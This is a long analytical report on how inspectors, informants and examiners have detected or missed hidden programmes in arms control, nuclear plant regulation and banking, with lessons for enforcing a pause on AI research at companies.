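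The inspectors had not obtained an admission about the weapons, though, until Kamel's departure prompted one. Because a senior insider might now talk, the Iraqi government came forward first and blamed him for hiding the information. UNSCOM's chairman met Kamel only after the main disclosures. Taylor, in *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, recalls that many people were surprised by how much Iraq revealed after more than four years of inspections.

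UNSCOM correctly inferred one hidden programme but, in the same months and with the same powers, badly underestimated another. In June 1995, its *Ninth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1995) expressed confidence in UNSCOM's "good overall picture" of Iraq's past chemical weapons. By October, the new documents had revealed a much larger programme for VX, a nerve agent, and at least $100 million of undeclared purchasing by Iraq's main chemical weapons establishment. Some munitions that Iraq had declared as chemical had been for biological agents.

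Few people worked on Iraq's biological programme in its early years. By Iraq's account, which UNSCOM had not yet verified, there were ten at the end of 1985 and about 18 after a move in 1987, and eight people ran the first production plant. A group that small might well have kept its secret, but it had to buy materials in bulk from abroad, and foreign suppliers had records of the sales. An inspector at an AI company could similarly compare a team's computing power with its declared work, but would probably miss small experiments.

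### Natanz

On 14 August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group told a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak, according to NDU Press' *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006* (2012). The IAEA asked Iran about them in September and planned a visit for October, but the visit did not take place until February 2003. At Natanz, Iran had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuges in a pilot plant and was building a much larger plant for over 50,000. Iran said its centrifuge research had begun about five years earlier.

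Iran could legally enrich uranium as long as it reported its activities. Under the rules it had accepted, it had to submit a new plant's design at least 180 days before bringing in nuclear material, and Natanz had not yet received any. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) therefore does not count the plant's secret construction as a breach. The breaches it lists concern Iran's 1991 import of 1.8 tonnes of uranium compounds, what Iran later did with them, and where. Iran acknowledged the import only after the supplier country had confirmed it in response to the agency's repeated questions.

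The press conference prompted an investigation that established an older violation, which had gone unreported for nearly twelve years. It also exposed a weakness in the rules, which let a country spend years building an enrichment plant before it had to tell anyone. In February 2003 Iran agreed to report new plants as soon as it decided to build them. A research pause would have a similar weakness if a company had to declare a project only when it reached a certain size, because the company could do a great deal of preparation without breaking the order.

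Iran at first refused to let inspectors into a Tehran workshop that had made centrifuge parts. It showed them some of the workshop in March 2003 and the rest in May, but by early June it had still not let them take samples there. Inspectors did take samples at Natanz, and RFE/RL (2003) reported in August that they had found traces of weapons-grade uranium. Iran said the traces came from contaminated imported equipment. As in Russia, the physical evidence cast doubt on the official account but did not settle the question.

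Nobody has publicly established who gave the exile group its information, but many people believe it was Israeli intelligence, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Revelations from inside Iran*. If so, Natanz was not really a case of an insider speaking out. The Congressional Research Service describes the Iranian exile groups' accuracy as mixed but says their revelations gave the IAEA leverage to investigate. A claim from an unreliable source can still be useful when inspectors can check it.

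### The embryo experiment that colleagues kept quiet about

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited using such embryos to start a pregnancy. Investigators in Guangdong province later found that he had assembled a team in 2016 and used a forged ethics approval to recruit couples. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

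Several scientists in the United States had known about the plan or the pregnancy for months. The Associated Press found that Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018 and replied that he disapproved. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford geneticist, heard about the plan early that year and told He that it was reckless. Neither went public or told the Chinese authorities. He Jiankui had confided in them, and no international body was responsible for receiving such a report.

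Antonio Regalado, a reporter for MIT Technology Review, broke the story after finding documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. No inspector was involved. He Jiankui had registered the trial himself that month and was already preparing to publicise the births. If he had wanted to keep the experiment secret, it might have stayed hidden for much longer.

Mello and Porteus were outside the project, had no apparent stake in its success and objected to it. They seem like the kind of witnesses an enforcer would want, but they voiced their disapproval only to He. A survey that found widespread support for a pause among AI researchers would therefore be weak evidence of how many would report a colleague. A known and protected place to report might have made a difference here, though one case can't show how much.

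### Curveball

Informants can also report programmes that do not exist. Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The Germans passed his claims to the Americans, and Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used them in his speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003, six weeks before the invasion of Iraq. In 2011, al-Janabi told the Guardian that he had made the story up.

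The story was believable because Iraq had lied about the same subject before. The 2002 US estimate noted that Iraq had hidden its biological programme until mid-1995 and that UNSCOM thought it might have made two to four times as much anthrax and botulinum toxin as it admitted. This past deception made analysts too ready to explain away contrary evidence. When satellite images showed a wall across the route that al-Janabi said the vehicles used, they suspected the Iraqis of trying to mislead them, reasoning that could have dismissed almost any evidence against him.

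The analysts also had little chance to test him, because German intelligence did not let the CIA question him directly until 2004, after the invasion. In February 2003, UN inspectors visited the site he had described and found nothing to support his account, but the decision to go to war was made before they finished. Baute complains that defectors could embellish or invent stories that nobody could verify, and asks how many of these concerns inspectors could have resolved if they had been in Iraq between 1998 and 2002.

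Inspectors did better than the informants this time. By March 2003, the IAEA had carried out 247 inspections at 147 sites and found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group (2004), which searched the country after the invasion, suspected that Iraq had hoped to resume biological weapons work one day, but found no direct evidence that it had used its home-produced growth media to make anthrax after 1991.

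Al-Janabi seems to have acted on his own, but governments have planted false stories too. After the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the American programme was continuing in secret. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the messages stopped that year. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that the deception had not influenced the Soviet decision to break the treaty, but he still calls the operation "incomprehensibly foolish". Under a research pause, a company could use a false report to damage a competitor. The competitor's leaders might also start cheating if they believed a false report that others already were.

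An enforcer therefore needs to be able to check a report quickly and drop it when the evidence points the other way. Anonymous reports make this harder because investigators may not be able to ask follow-up questions. Knowing the source's identity is not enough, though, since Al-Janabi's handlers knew who he was.

### The programmes that nobody found

Hagen's objection to Grimes, that nobody can count the secrets that were kept, applies to weapons programmes too. The share of programmes that come to light is

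discovered / (discovered + undiscovered).

We cannot work out how often secret programmes are detected from the histories of those that were, because we don't know how many were missed. If investigators have found ten, the detection rate could be 100% if they missed none or 10% if they missed 90. Adding more cases would not help, because every new case would also be one that came to light.

Known cases probably understate the average time that covert programmes stay secret, because they exclude programmes that are still hidden. The Soviet biological weapons programme ran for 14 years in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention before Pasechnik defected, and Iraq's nuclear programme ran for about a decade before inspectors exposed it. Even a known programme can have undiscovered parts. Pasechnik and Alibek both worked for Biopreparat, which Kelly places at the edge of the Soviet effort,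 and no foreign inspector has seen what the military laboratories were doing.

Defectors may also get too much credit, because they write memoirs and give interviews, while intelligence agencies often keep quiet about what they find and how. An opposition group publicly revealed Natanz, for example, but Israeli intelligence may have been behind the disclosure. Judging cases only by how they first became public would therefore overestimate how often insiders expose a programme.

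Programmes that inspectors prevented are also missing. Baute believes that the inspections in Iraq deterred prohibited work on any significant scale, though he admits that deterrence is hard to measure. The Iraq Survey Group's findings are consistent with that, but sanctions were also in force and may have contributed. An inspection system that deterred all violations would produce no discoveries, as would one that missed them all.

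## Resident inspectors at nuclear plants and missile factories

Most inspectors in Iraq and Russia were visitors, and their hosts often had time to remove evidence before they arrived. Resident inspectors give a host much less opportunity to do that. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has kept inspectors at civilian power plants since the 1970s. From 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union also kept inspectors at the gates of each other's missile factories.

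### How the NRC programme works

NRC inspectors used to travel to plants from five regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, according to *Placing Resident Inspectors at Nuclear Powerplant Sites* (1979), a review by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. In 1974 the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, began a trial with two inspectors covering four reactor sites between them. The NRC launched the full programme in 1978, starting with 20 sites. The NRC reported having 40 inspectors in place by the end of September 1979, short of its target of 49 partly because the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had diverted its staff. After the accident, it set a minimum of one resident per site. Every plant now has at least two, and the NRC employs about 150 in all, including some at fuel factories and construction sites.

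A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70 (reproduced on FindLaw), gives resident inspectors their right of access. A plant's owner must open its records, premises and activities to inspection and provide a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear the inspector. Once residents have passed the usual identity, security and radiation checks, they must have "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived. A copy on CustomsMobile confirms that the access wording was still in force in February 2026.

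Giving inspectors the same access as regular employees works well at a power plant, because staff need to reach the equipment to run it. It would work less well at an AI company, where a regular employee may have no access to a restricted project. An order based on this rule would have to give inspectors the same access as the company's most trusted staff.

Resident inspectors usually live near the plant, so the NRC tries to keep them from growing close to the people they inspect. They can stay at one plant for at most seven years, must disclose any earlier relationships with its staff or contractors, and are told to avoid social events that plant employees attend.

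On an ordinary day, residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether anything worries them. They also read the company's fault reports to see whether it has fixed the faults. Because residents take safety allegations from employees, the programme is partly a whistleblower channel.

A resident who finds a significant problem tells the operators and NRC managers, and the NRC then considers enforcement. It grades findings by their importance to safety, and anything above the lowest grade brings extra inspections. A minor breach usually results in a "non-cited violation", which goes into a report that the company has 30 days to contest, as in a 2026 NRC report on the Millstone plant in Connecticut. In the most serious cases, the NRC can order a reactor shut down. The residents' findings appear in public reports every quarter, according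 to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*.

### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had just machined a cracked nozzle on the lid of the reactor vessel when it tipped to one side. Acid had eaten through the more than six inches of steel that should have held the nozzle in place, leaving a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed for the purpose, was left to hold in the reactor's pressure.

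The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boron to help control the nuclear reaction. Water had leaked through a crack in the nozzle and left boric acid on the lid. The industry and the NRC expected the acid to dry into harmless crystals on the hot metal. Tests had shown that wet acid from a leak too small for a plant's instruments to measure directly could remove about four inches of steel a year, but few people at the NRC knew of these results.

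The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed that September, reconstructs what the residents knew. Coolant had been escaping from an unknown source for years. The leak reached 0.8 gallons a minute in 1999, mainly because of a change to the pipework, and fell to between 0.1 and 0.3 when the company reversed the change. Both levels were above the normal rate of less than 0.1 but under the legal limit of one gallon a minute.

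Staff had replaced the filters in the radiation monitors monthly, but the filters began to clog so quickly that they sometimes needed replacing daily. In 1999 a laboratory found iron oxide in them, which meant that steel was corroding somewhere in the building. At three consecutive refuelling shutdowns, in 1996, 1998 and 2000, the company found boric acid on the lid.

The task force concluded that someone could have put these facts together and worked out that the nozzles were leaking and the lid was corroding. The residents knew most or all of these facts by spring 2000. Five consecutive inspection reports in 1999 discussed the leak or its effects. The residents' supervisor recorded the symptoms in his logbook for about three years and regularly raised plant problems at regional staff meetings. Nobody ordered an inspection to find the cause, because the leak was below the limit and the company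 had plausible explanations for it.

The senior resident learned of the deposits on the lid at the start of the 2000 shutdown. He remembered a small amount of white crystals, although one of the two company reports he might have read described about 15 gallons of red-brown material and included photographs. He had reviewed the company's corrosion programme favourably the year before and trusted it to deal with the problem. He did not investigate or tell his supervisor.

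The NRC had another chance in February 2001, when a team checked how the company handled its own fault reports. Plant staff can write thousands of these a year, so the team chose which ones to read from a list of short summaries. The summary for the deposits mentioned a boric acid leak but not its colour or quantity, and the team did not choose that report.

The residents had access to the reactor building and entered it seven times during each of the 1998 and 2000 shutdowns. The task force found that inspectors at three other sites made between four and 16 visits in comparable periods. The NRC considered Davis-Besse a good performer, and the agency's regional managers were concentrating on plants with worse records.

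The damage came to light after the NRC demanded a specific examination. After another plant found dangerous nozzle cracks in 2001, the NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. Davis-Besse's owner wanted to wait until spring. The NRC began drafting a shutdown order, then let the reactor run until 16 February 2002 on condition that the company examine every nozzle. The company found cracks during that examination, and the repair work uncovered the cavity. The resident inspectors had seen the symptoms for years, but the NRC made more progress once it specified what the company had to measure.

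### The fuel practice at Millstone

At Millstone, inspectors failed to stop a practice that the plant's licensing documents ruled out. During refueling, operators move used fuel into a pool of water, where it continues to give off heat. The safety analysis for Unit 1 assumed that the fuel would first cool in the reactor for a set time. The owner, Northeast Utilities, moved it sooner and sometimes emptied the whole core at once, which helped shorten shutdowns.

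George Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, and a citizens' group called We the People petitioned the NRC to act. They alleged that the company had knowingly broken its licence for about 20 years and had obtained changes to it through false statements, according to NRC (1996). In November 1995, NRC staff held a public meeting near the plant to discuss the practice.

NRC investigators confirmed much of Galatis's complaint. In a later notice of violation, the NRC found that the company had moved fuel too early without the necessary analysis, used unapproved cooling arrangements, and twice given the NRC incomplete and inaccurate information about its practices. The NRC attributed the violations to "careless disregard" of its requirements, a lesser charge than the deliberate lawbreaking Galatis had alleged.

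The site had plenty of inspectors. An NRC inspection report (1990) lists a senior resident inspector and one more resident for each of the three reactors. Moving a reactor's fuel is a large and conspicuous operation, so it is hard to believe that none of them knew about it. But to recognise the breach, they would have had to compare the time of the move with an assumption in the safety analysis.

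The problem went beyond these four inspectors. When the NRC surveyed other plants, it found that nine sites with fifteen reactors needed to change their practices or licensing documents. Some appeared to have made the same mistake as Millstone. As late as 2015, the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that inspectors did not check fuel pools regularly and could overlook them.

Galatis knew both what the plant did and what its documents allowed. Investigators could check his comparison against the plant's records without relying on his word or his motives. They could similarly check an AI employee's report that a training run exceeded a written limit, but an employee who reported that a colleague's safety project was really capabilities research would be asking them to accept a disputed interpretation.

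### Fewer inspection hours since 2025

In 2025, the NRC told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure, instead of aiming between the minimum and maximum as before. On 25 March 2026, its commissioners voted for further changes. Together with proposed changes to security inspections, these cut each plant's routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. Routine security inspections alone fall from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). By 2028, plants will lead the mock attacks that test their guards, while the NRC observes.

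Officials told CNN that the cuts would not affect resident inspectors (Nilsen, 2026, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). That seems true of their posts but not of all their work. The NRC has abolished five resident inspection procedures and kept eight, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC moved the most important parts of the abolished procedures into others, but the total hours still fell.

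This weakens the case for resident inspectors as a lasting commitment, because an agency can leave them in place and quietly give them less to do. The NRC is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in 2026 that 510 employees, many of them senior experts, had left in 16 months, while only 59 had joined, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*.

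The NRC says that plants have performed better since 2000 and that the abolished procedures rarely found problems. The second reason is weak. In September 2001, the agency cancelled its procedure for checking boric acid corrosion programmes because inspectors had used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. Workers found the hole at Davis-Besse less than six months later.

The commissioners did keep the type of team inspection that passed over the Davis-Besse reports. But it will now take place every three years, with two people instead of four, and cover only how companies correct their own faults (Obadina and Siwy, *Inspection Procedure Changes*). Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the NRC, told Nilsen that self-inspection had overlooked safety problems at Fukushima, the Japanese plant that melted down in 2011.

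### The missile factories at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled three of the banned types, including the SS-20, and was still making a permitted missile, the SS-25. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the factory in similar canisters on similar railcars, so the United States wanted to be sure that no SS-20 was leaving inside an SS-25 canister.

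The INF Treaty let each country keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, day and night, for up to 13 years. The inspectors could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not enter the plant, according to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a US history posted online by the Federation of American Scientists. At Votkinsk, the Americans could stop any railcar large and heavy enough to hold a banned missile, then weigh and measure it. They later used an X-ray system called CargoScan to measure the missile's second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25. Eight times a year, they could also choose a canister at random and look inside.

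The usefulness of these openings depended on how many missiles the plant shipped. If it shipped 80 in a year and one was a disguised SS-20, the inspectors would have had a 10% chance of opening its canister. If ten of the 80 were disguised, the chance of opening at least one would have been about 67%. CargoScan could do better because it could check every missile that left. Either test would give a clear result with little risk of a false alarm, without requiring the Soviet Union to reveal how it built the SS-25.

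The Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a factory had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile. They patrolled the fence and inspected cargo above an agreed size (3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter), while American escorts confirmed their measurements. Their new apartments had a swimming pool and a tennis court. The Americans at Votkinsk lived on about two and a half acres and could leave only with an escort, after asking a day in advance.

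Even this narrow arrangement broke down briefly. CargoScan was not ready until January 1990, a year and a half after the first inspectors arrived, and Soviet officials then objected to its safety and operating procedures. On 1 March they refused to let a missile go through it. The missile's railcar sat under American observation until 9 March, when Soviet officials announced that the railcar was leaving. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the inspectors had its canister opened, but two more missiles left that day without being X-rayed. The US secretary of state protested, experts from both countries spent five days at the plant, and CargoScan was working by the end of the month.

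The inspectors knew at once that the Soviet side had denied them a measurement they were entitled to, so the dispute went straight to senior officials. The two countries also had a joint commission that had been settling practical disputes since June 1988. An inspector in an AI company, by contrast, might never learn that someone had left an experiment out of the logs.

The INF inspections ended after 13 years, although a later treaty on long-range missiles extended the American stay at Votkinsk, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. From at least 2013, the United States complained that Russia was violating the INF Treaty, and it withdrew in 2019. The alleged violation involved a different type of missile, a ground-launched cruise missile called the 9M729. The United States gave Russia evidence that included the coordinates of test flights and the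 names of the companies involved, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018). Inspectors at one factory's gate could not have seen tests elsewhere, just as inspectors at Iraq's declared facilities could not see into the undeclared buildings.

### What the inspectors had to recognise

At Votkinsk, the treaty's negotiators had found a measurement that distinguished a banned missile from a permitted one. An inspector with a working X-ray machine could tell the two apart without knowing what the Soviet Union intended or whether its explanations were honest.

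Davis-Besse also had a written limit, but it covered the rate of a leak rather than the damage a leak could do. A leak of a fifth of a gallon a minute was well within the limit, which reassured the inspectors, but it could still dissolve the reactor lid. They could see the danger only by interpreting rust, filters and crystals together. Millstone had a suitable limit, but no inspector was routinely assigned to check the plant's practice against it. Inspectors did best where the limit closely matched what was forbidden and they checked compliance every time.

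A research pause could include limits of this kind, such as a cap on the computing power used in one training run. Resident inspectors could compare each run with the cap if the records were complete. But a cap high enough to allow ordinary work might have the same weakness as the leak limit at Davis-Besse, since researchers can develop important methods on eight H100s. A lower cap would catch more of that research but also much permitted work.

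Without a suitable limit, inspectors would have to judge each project's purpose. Inspecting a whole lab would give them far more to read than any NRC resident has, and they would face the same difficulty as the team that chose fault reports from short summaries. They would also hear plausible explanations from people who understood the work better than they did.

These cases provide much less evidence about deterrence. The history of the first three years at Votkinsk mentions no disguised SS-20. That would be expected whether the inspectors deterred cheating or Soviet leaders never planned to cheat at that plant. The inspectors at the gate would also have found nothing if their presence had led Soviet leaders to move production to a secret site.

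It is equally hard to tell how much residents have contributed to the safety of American nuclear plants. Comparing plants with and without residents might help, but every plant now has them. The comparison was possible only during the programme's gradual start, when new rules prompted by the Three Mile Island accident could also have affected safety. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors "have found stuff the plants did not find", some of it significant. Nobody can count the faults that plant managers fixed because they expected an inspector to see them.

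## Measured effects of bank examiners and outside auditors

Unlike nuclear power, banking allows a comparison between companies with more and less inspection. Some American banks have lost their examiners, or received extra attention from them, for reasons unrelated to the banks' conduct, while the examination of similar banks under the same rules did not change. Economists have used these cases to estimate how much difference examiners make. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers went further and randomly assigned auditors to factories.

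### What bank examiners can demand

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, assign full-time teams to the largest banks. Many of these examiners have had desks inside the banks. By law, an OCC examiner may examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath.

Examiners used to visit about once a year and judge the quality of the loans on the books that day. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) explains that since the 1990s they have paid more attention to how a bank manages its risks. At a large bank, much of the work now concerns risk models, internal controls and governance, which take a good deal of judgement to assess.

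An examiner who finds a weakness usually issues a "matter requiring attention", or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank then proposes a plan with deadlines, and supervisors track its progress. If the bank does too little, they can fine it or restrict its growth, dividends and mergers.

Bank supervisors rate each bank from 1 (safest) to 5. They publish formal enforcement actions but keep the ratings and most of their findings confidential, partly because a bad rating could make depositors rush to withdraw their money, and partly because managers may speak more frankly if competitors and reporters will not hear what they say. An AI company has no depositors, but it would probably make the second argument and add that publication could expose its trade secrets. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling whether the examiners are doing their job. The NRC publishes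 its resident inspectors' findings every quarter, so those inspectors are easier to hold to account.

### The savings banks that lost their supervisors

In the early 1980s, regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. The regional bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, covered five states, including Texas. In September 1983, federal officials moved it to Dallas at a few months' notice, mainly because Dallas had better flight connections. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than move. Only two field supervisors stayed, and they were responsible for almost 500 thrifts.

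Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, use the move as a natural experiment, meaning an accident that works somewhat like a randomized trial. They compare the district's 167 federally chartered thrifts with federally chartered thrifts elsewhere, which followed the same rules but kept their supervisors. Their main measure is the share of a thrift's assets in riskier property investments, such as loans to developers, which Congress had recently made easier. They estimate the effect of losing supervisors as

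(change in the district) − (change elsewhere).

Examinations per thrift fell by 28% in the year after the move. Total examination time fell by more, because many of the remaining examinations lasted only part of a day instead of several days. Kandrac and Schlusche use 17,070 observations, each covering one thrift at one reporting date between the end of 1981 and mid-1985. The risky share, which had averaged 9.8% in the district at the end of 1982, rose by 3.3 to 5 percentage points more there than elsewhere, depending on which other factors they adjust for. By the end of 1985 the gap was more than 7 points. The district's thrifts also grew 15% to 21% faster.

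Kandrac and Schlusche also found an effect of about 5 points when they compared only Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, neither of which produced much oil. This makes it less likely that the result was due to the falling price of oil, on which Texas and Louisiana depended. Commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no comparable change.

The unsupervised thrifts' own reports misleadingly made them look as if they were becoming safer. Their reported capital, the cushion that absorbs a bank's losses, rose by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of assets relative to other thrifts. Without accounting items such as goodwill and deferred losses, it fell by about one point.

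At the start of 1986, the other districts agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Examinations rose to more than three times their 1985 number, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Department of Justice, largely because of what the visitors found. The extra risk-taking stopped growing when the visitors arrived. Of the bank studies, this one comes closest to showing the discovery of hidden wrongdoing. However, a referral is not a conviction, and nobody knows how many of the offences the original supervisors would have caught. Still, the visitors found a great deal once there were enough of them, even though they had no previous knowledge of these thrifts.

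Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 additional failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund $5.4 billion, though they describe the calculation as rough. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), keeps the main conclusions. Both economists worked at the Federal Reserve Board, which has an interest in showing that supervision works, but the placebo test with commercial banks makes their result fairly convincing. Because supervision almost disappeared for two years, the result is much stronger evidence for having some inspectors than for adding a third or fourth inspector.

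### Extra hours and closed offices

Hirtle and her co-authors study the value of extra supervision. The Federal Reserve's twelve districts have kept their 1913 boundaries, although some now contain many more large banks than others. Each district concentrates on its own biggest banks, so a bank that ranks fourth in one district gets more attention than a bank of the same size that ranks tenth in another.

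Supervisors' time records for 2006 to 2014 confirm this, showing that the top-ranked banks received about twice as many hours as similar banks elsewhere. For 1991 to 2014, Hirtle and colleagues matched 2,959 quarterly observations of top-ranked banks with two lower-ranked banks each, chosen for similar size, complexity and business. The share of troubled loans was about half a percentage point, or 25%, lower at the top-ranked banks, though the statistical evidence is only moderate. Their earnings were about 40% less volatile. The differences were largest in downturns, and the top-ranked banks were no less profitable and grew no more slowly.

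These comparisons leave out the largest banks, because no bank of comparable size ranks low in another district. The biggest top-ranked bank with a match had just under $100 billion in assets. The results come from medium-sized and fairly large banks, whereas a research pause would mainly concern a few very large organizations. Hirtle and her co-authors, who worked at the New York Fed, also acknowledge that they cannot tell which of the supervisors' actions made the difference, or rule out some unmeasured advantage of being a district's leading bank.

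Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2017), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, examined what happened when the OCC closed some of its local offices. They traced the offices through three decades of internal telephone directories and had about 314,000 quarterly observations of banks. The closures were not random, because the OCC usually closed a small office to merge it with a larger neighbour that was losing business. But the researchers could compare banks in the same metropolitan area at the same time.

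After a closure, the affected banks' capital ratio fell by 2.3% relative to other banks, or by 3.7% in the stricter comparison within a metropolitan area. These are proportional changes, so a 3.7% fall would take a bank's capital from 8% of its assets to about 7.7%. *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), a summary by the same researchers, reports that the banks did this deliberately, raising dividends by 10% more than unaffected banks. The effect lasted over four years. Banks did the opposite when an office opened nearby. State-chartered banks, which the OCC did not supervise, did not react to closures.

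Bank failures rose slightly two to three years after a closure, by an average of about five per 10,000 banks per quarter. The increase was smaller and less certain in the stricter comparison. Gopalan and his co-authors attribute the effects to distance, since nearby supervisors can learn things that do not appear in accounts. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker, because longer driving times made a clear difference only in a subgroup with less than a tenth of the observations.

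*The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*, by Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage, also finds that banks took more risk after their supervisors' office closed. Those banks had larger loan losses and more failures in the 2008–09 crisis. The two studies may include some of the same closures, so they are not entirely independent, but their agreement is reassuring.

### Examiners who defer to the bank

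Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees more than the public. It can happen without bribery, because an examiner who works with the same managers every day may grow to like them, depend on them for information or hope for a job with them. Local offices make capture more likely, so the effect of closing them was uncertain in advance. Banks became riskier when their familiar supervisors moved away, whereas they should have become safer if capture had been the bigger problem. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that local supervision is worth having.

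In the same study, banks that had dealt with the closed office for longer reacted less to losing it. If supervisors had become steadily more effective as they got to know a bank, those banks should have reacted most. The supervisors may have become lenient over the years, or the banks may have learned good habits that lasted after the office closed. The first explanation would support rules like the NRC's seven-year limit on a resident's posting.

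The choice of examiner also matters. Federal and state examiners take turns at some state-chartered banks, and a 2014 study by Sumit Agarwal and colleagues, cited by Hirtle and her co-authors, found that the two repeatedly rated the same banks differently. According to Kandrac and Schlusche, banks with a lenient supervisor put off corrections until a stricter one arrived. If two agencies took turns inspecting AI companies, a company might similarly hold its borderline projects until the more lenient agency's turn.

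More direct evidence of deference comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. After the financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, gave Columbia University finance professor David Beim unlimited access to investigate why the bank had failed to see the collapse coming, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014).

Beim's 2009 report described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own superiors. The search for consensus weakened what they wrote. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring people willing to disagree, even if they were disruptive. He did not measure how often deference had changed a decision, and his evidence came from interviews at one institution shortly after a major failure, although the staff had little to gain by describing themselves this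 way.

Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in late 2011 and worked as an examiner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed and pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012, after seven months.

Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published parts of them in September 2014. In one conversation, a senior supervisor called a Goldman transaction "legal but shady". The team raised the transaction with Goldman but did not press the matter. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed Segarra over her findings, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit in 2014 without a trial. The recordings cover one team at one bank, and she chose when to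 record, so they cannot show how widespread the problem was.

Because bank supervision is confidential, outsiders learned of this dispute only when an examiner broke the rules. The enforcer of a research pause would probably have similar secrecy rules, since its inspectors would see valuable code. Inspectors would then need a protected way to report a superior who suppressed a finding. The superior could have an honest reason for doing so. Segarra's may have had one, since the two sides disagreed about what counted as an adequate policy. Disagreements over what counts as prohibited research would be at least as common.

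### The warnings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023, the day after customers tried to withdraw more than $40 billion. Its supervisors at the Federal Reserve already knew about many of its weaknesses. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average at comparable banks, according to a Fed review that Vice Chair Michael Barr led and published that April.

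In late 2021, supervisors issued six findings on how the bank planned for a sudden loss of deposits. In 2022, they criticised its board and risk management and lowered its governance rating. That summer, they began work on a memorandum of understanding, a confidential agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. In November, they issued a finding on its exposure to rising interest rates, which had reduced the value of its bonds. They had still not completed the memorandum when the bank failed, about seven months after they began work on it.

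Barr concluded that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was, and had not made it promptly fix the problems they did find. He partly blamed a shift in the Fed's supervisory policy, which had led staff to gather more evidence before acting. This evidence comes from the Fed's review of itself, but the findings were unflattering to the Fed.

The delay affects the arithmetic of deterrence. The 25% threshold in the earlier example, where a company stood to lose $30 billion, assumes that detection leads to the penalty. If inspectors found half of all breaches and their superiors acted in time on half of those, the effective probability would be

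0.5 × 0.5 = 25%,

which only just reaches the threshold. An order could reduce the delay by fixing some consequences in advance, such as an automatic stop to a disputed training run until officials have reviewed it. False alarms would then cost companies more.

### The auditors in Gujarat

Bank examiners work for the government. In many other industries, a company chooses and pays a private auditor, who may lose the client by reporting bad news. The Indian state of Gujarat began using this system in 1996 for factories with a high potential for pollution. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured its emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

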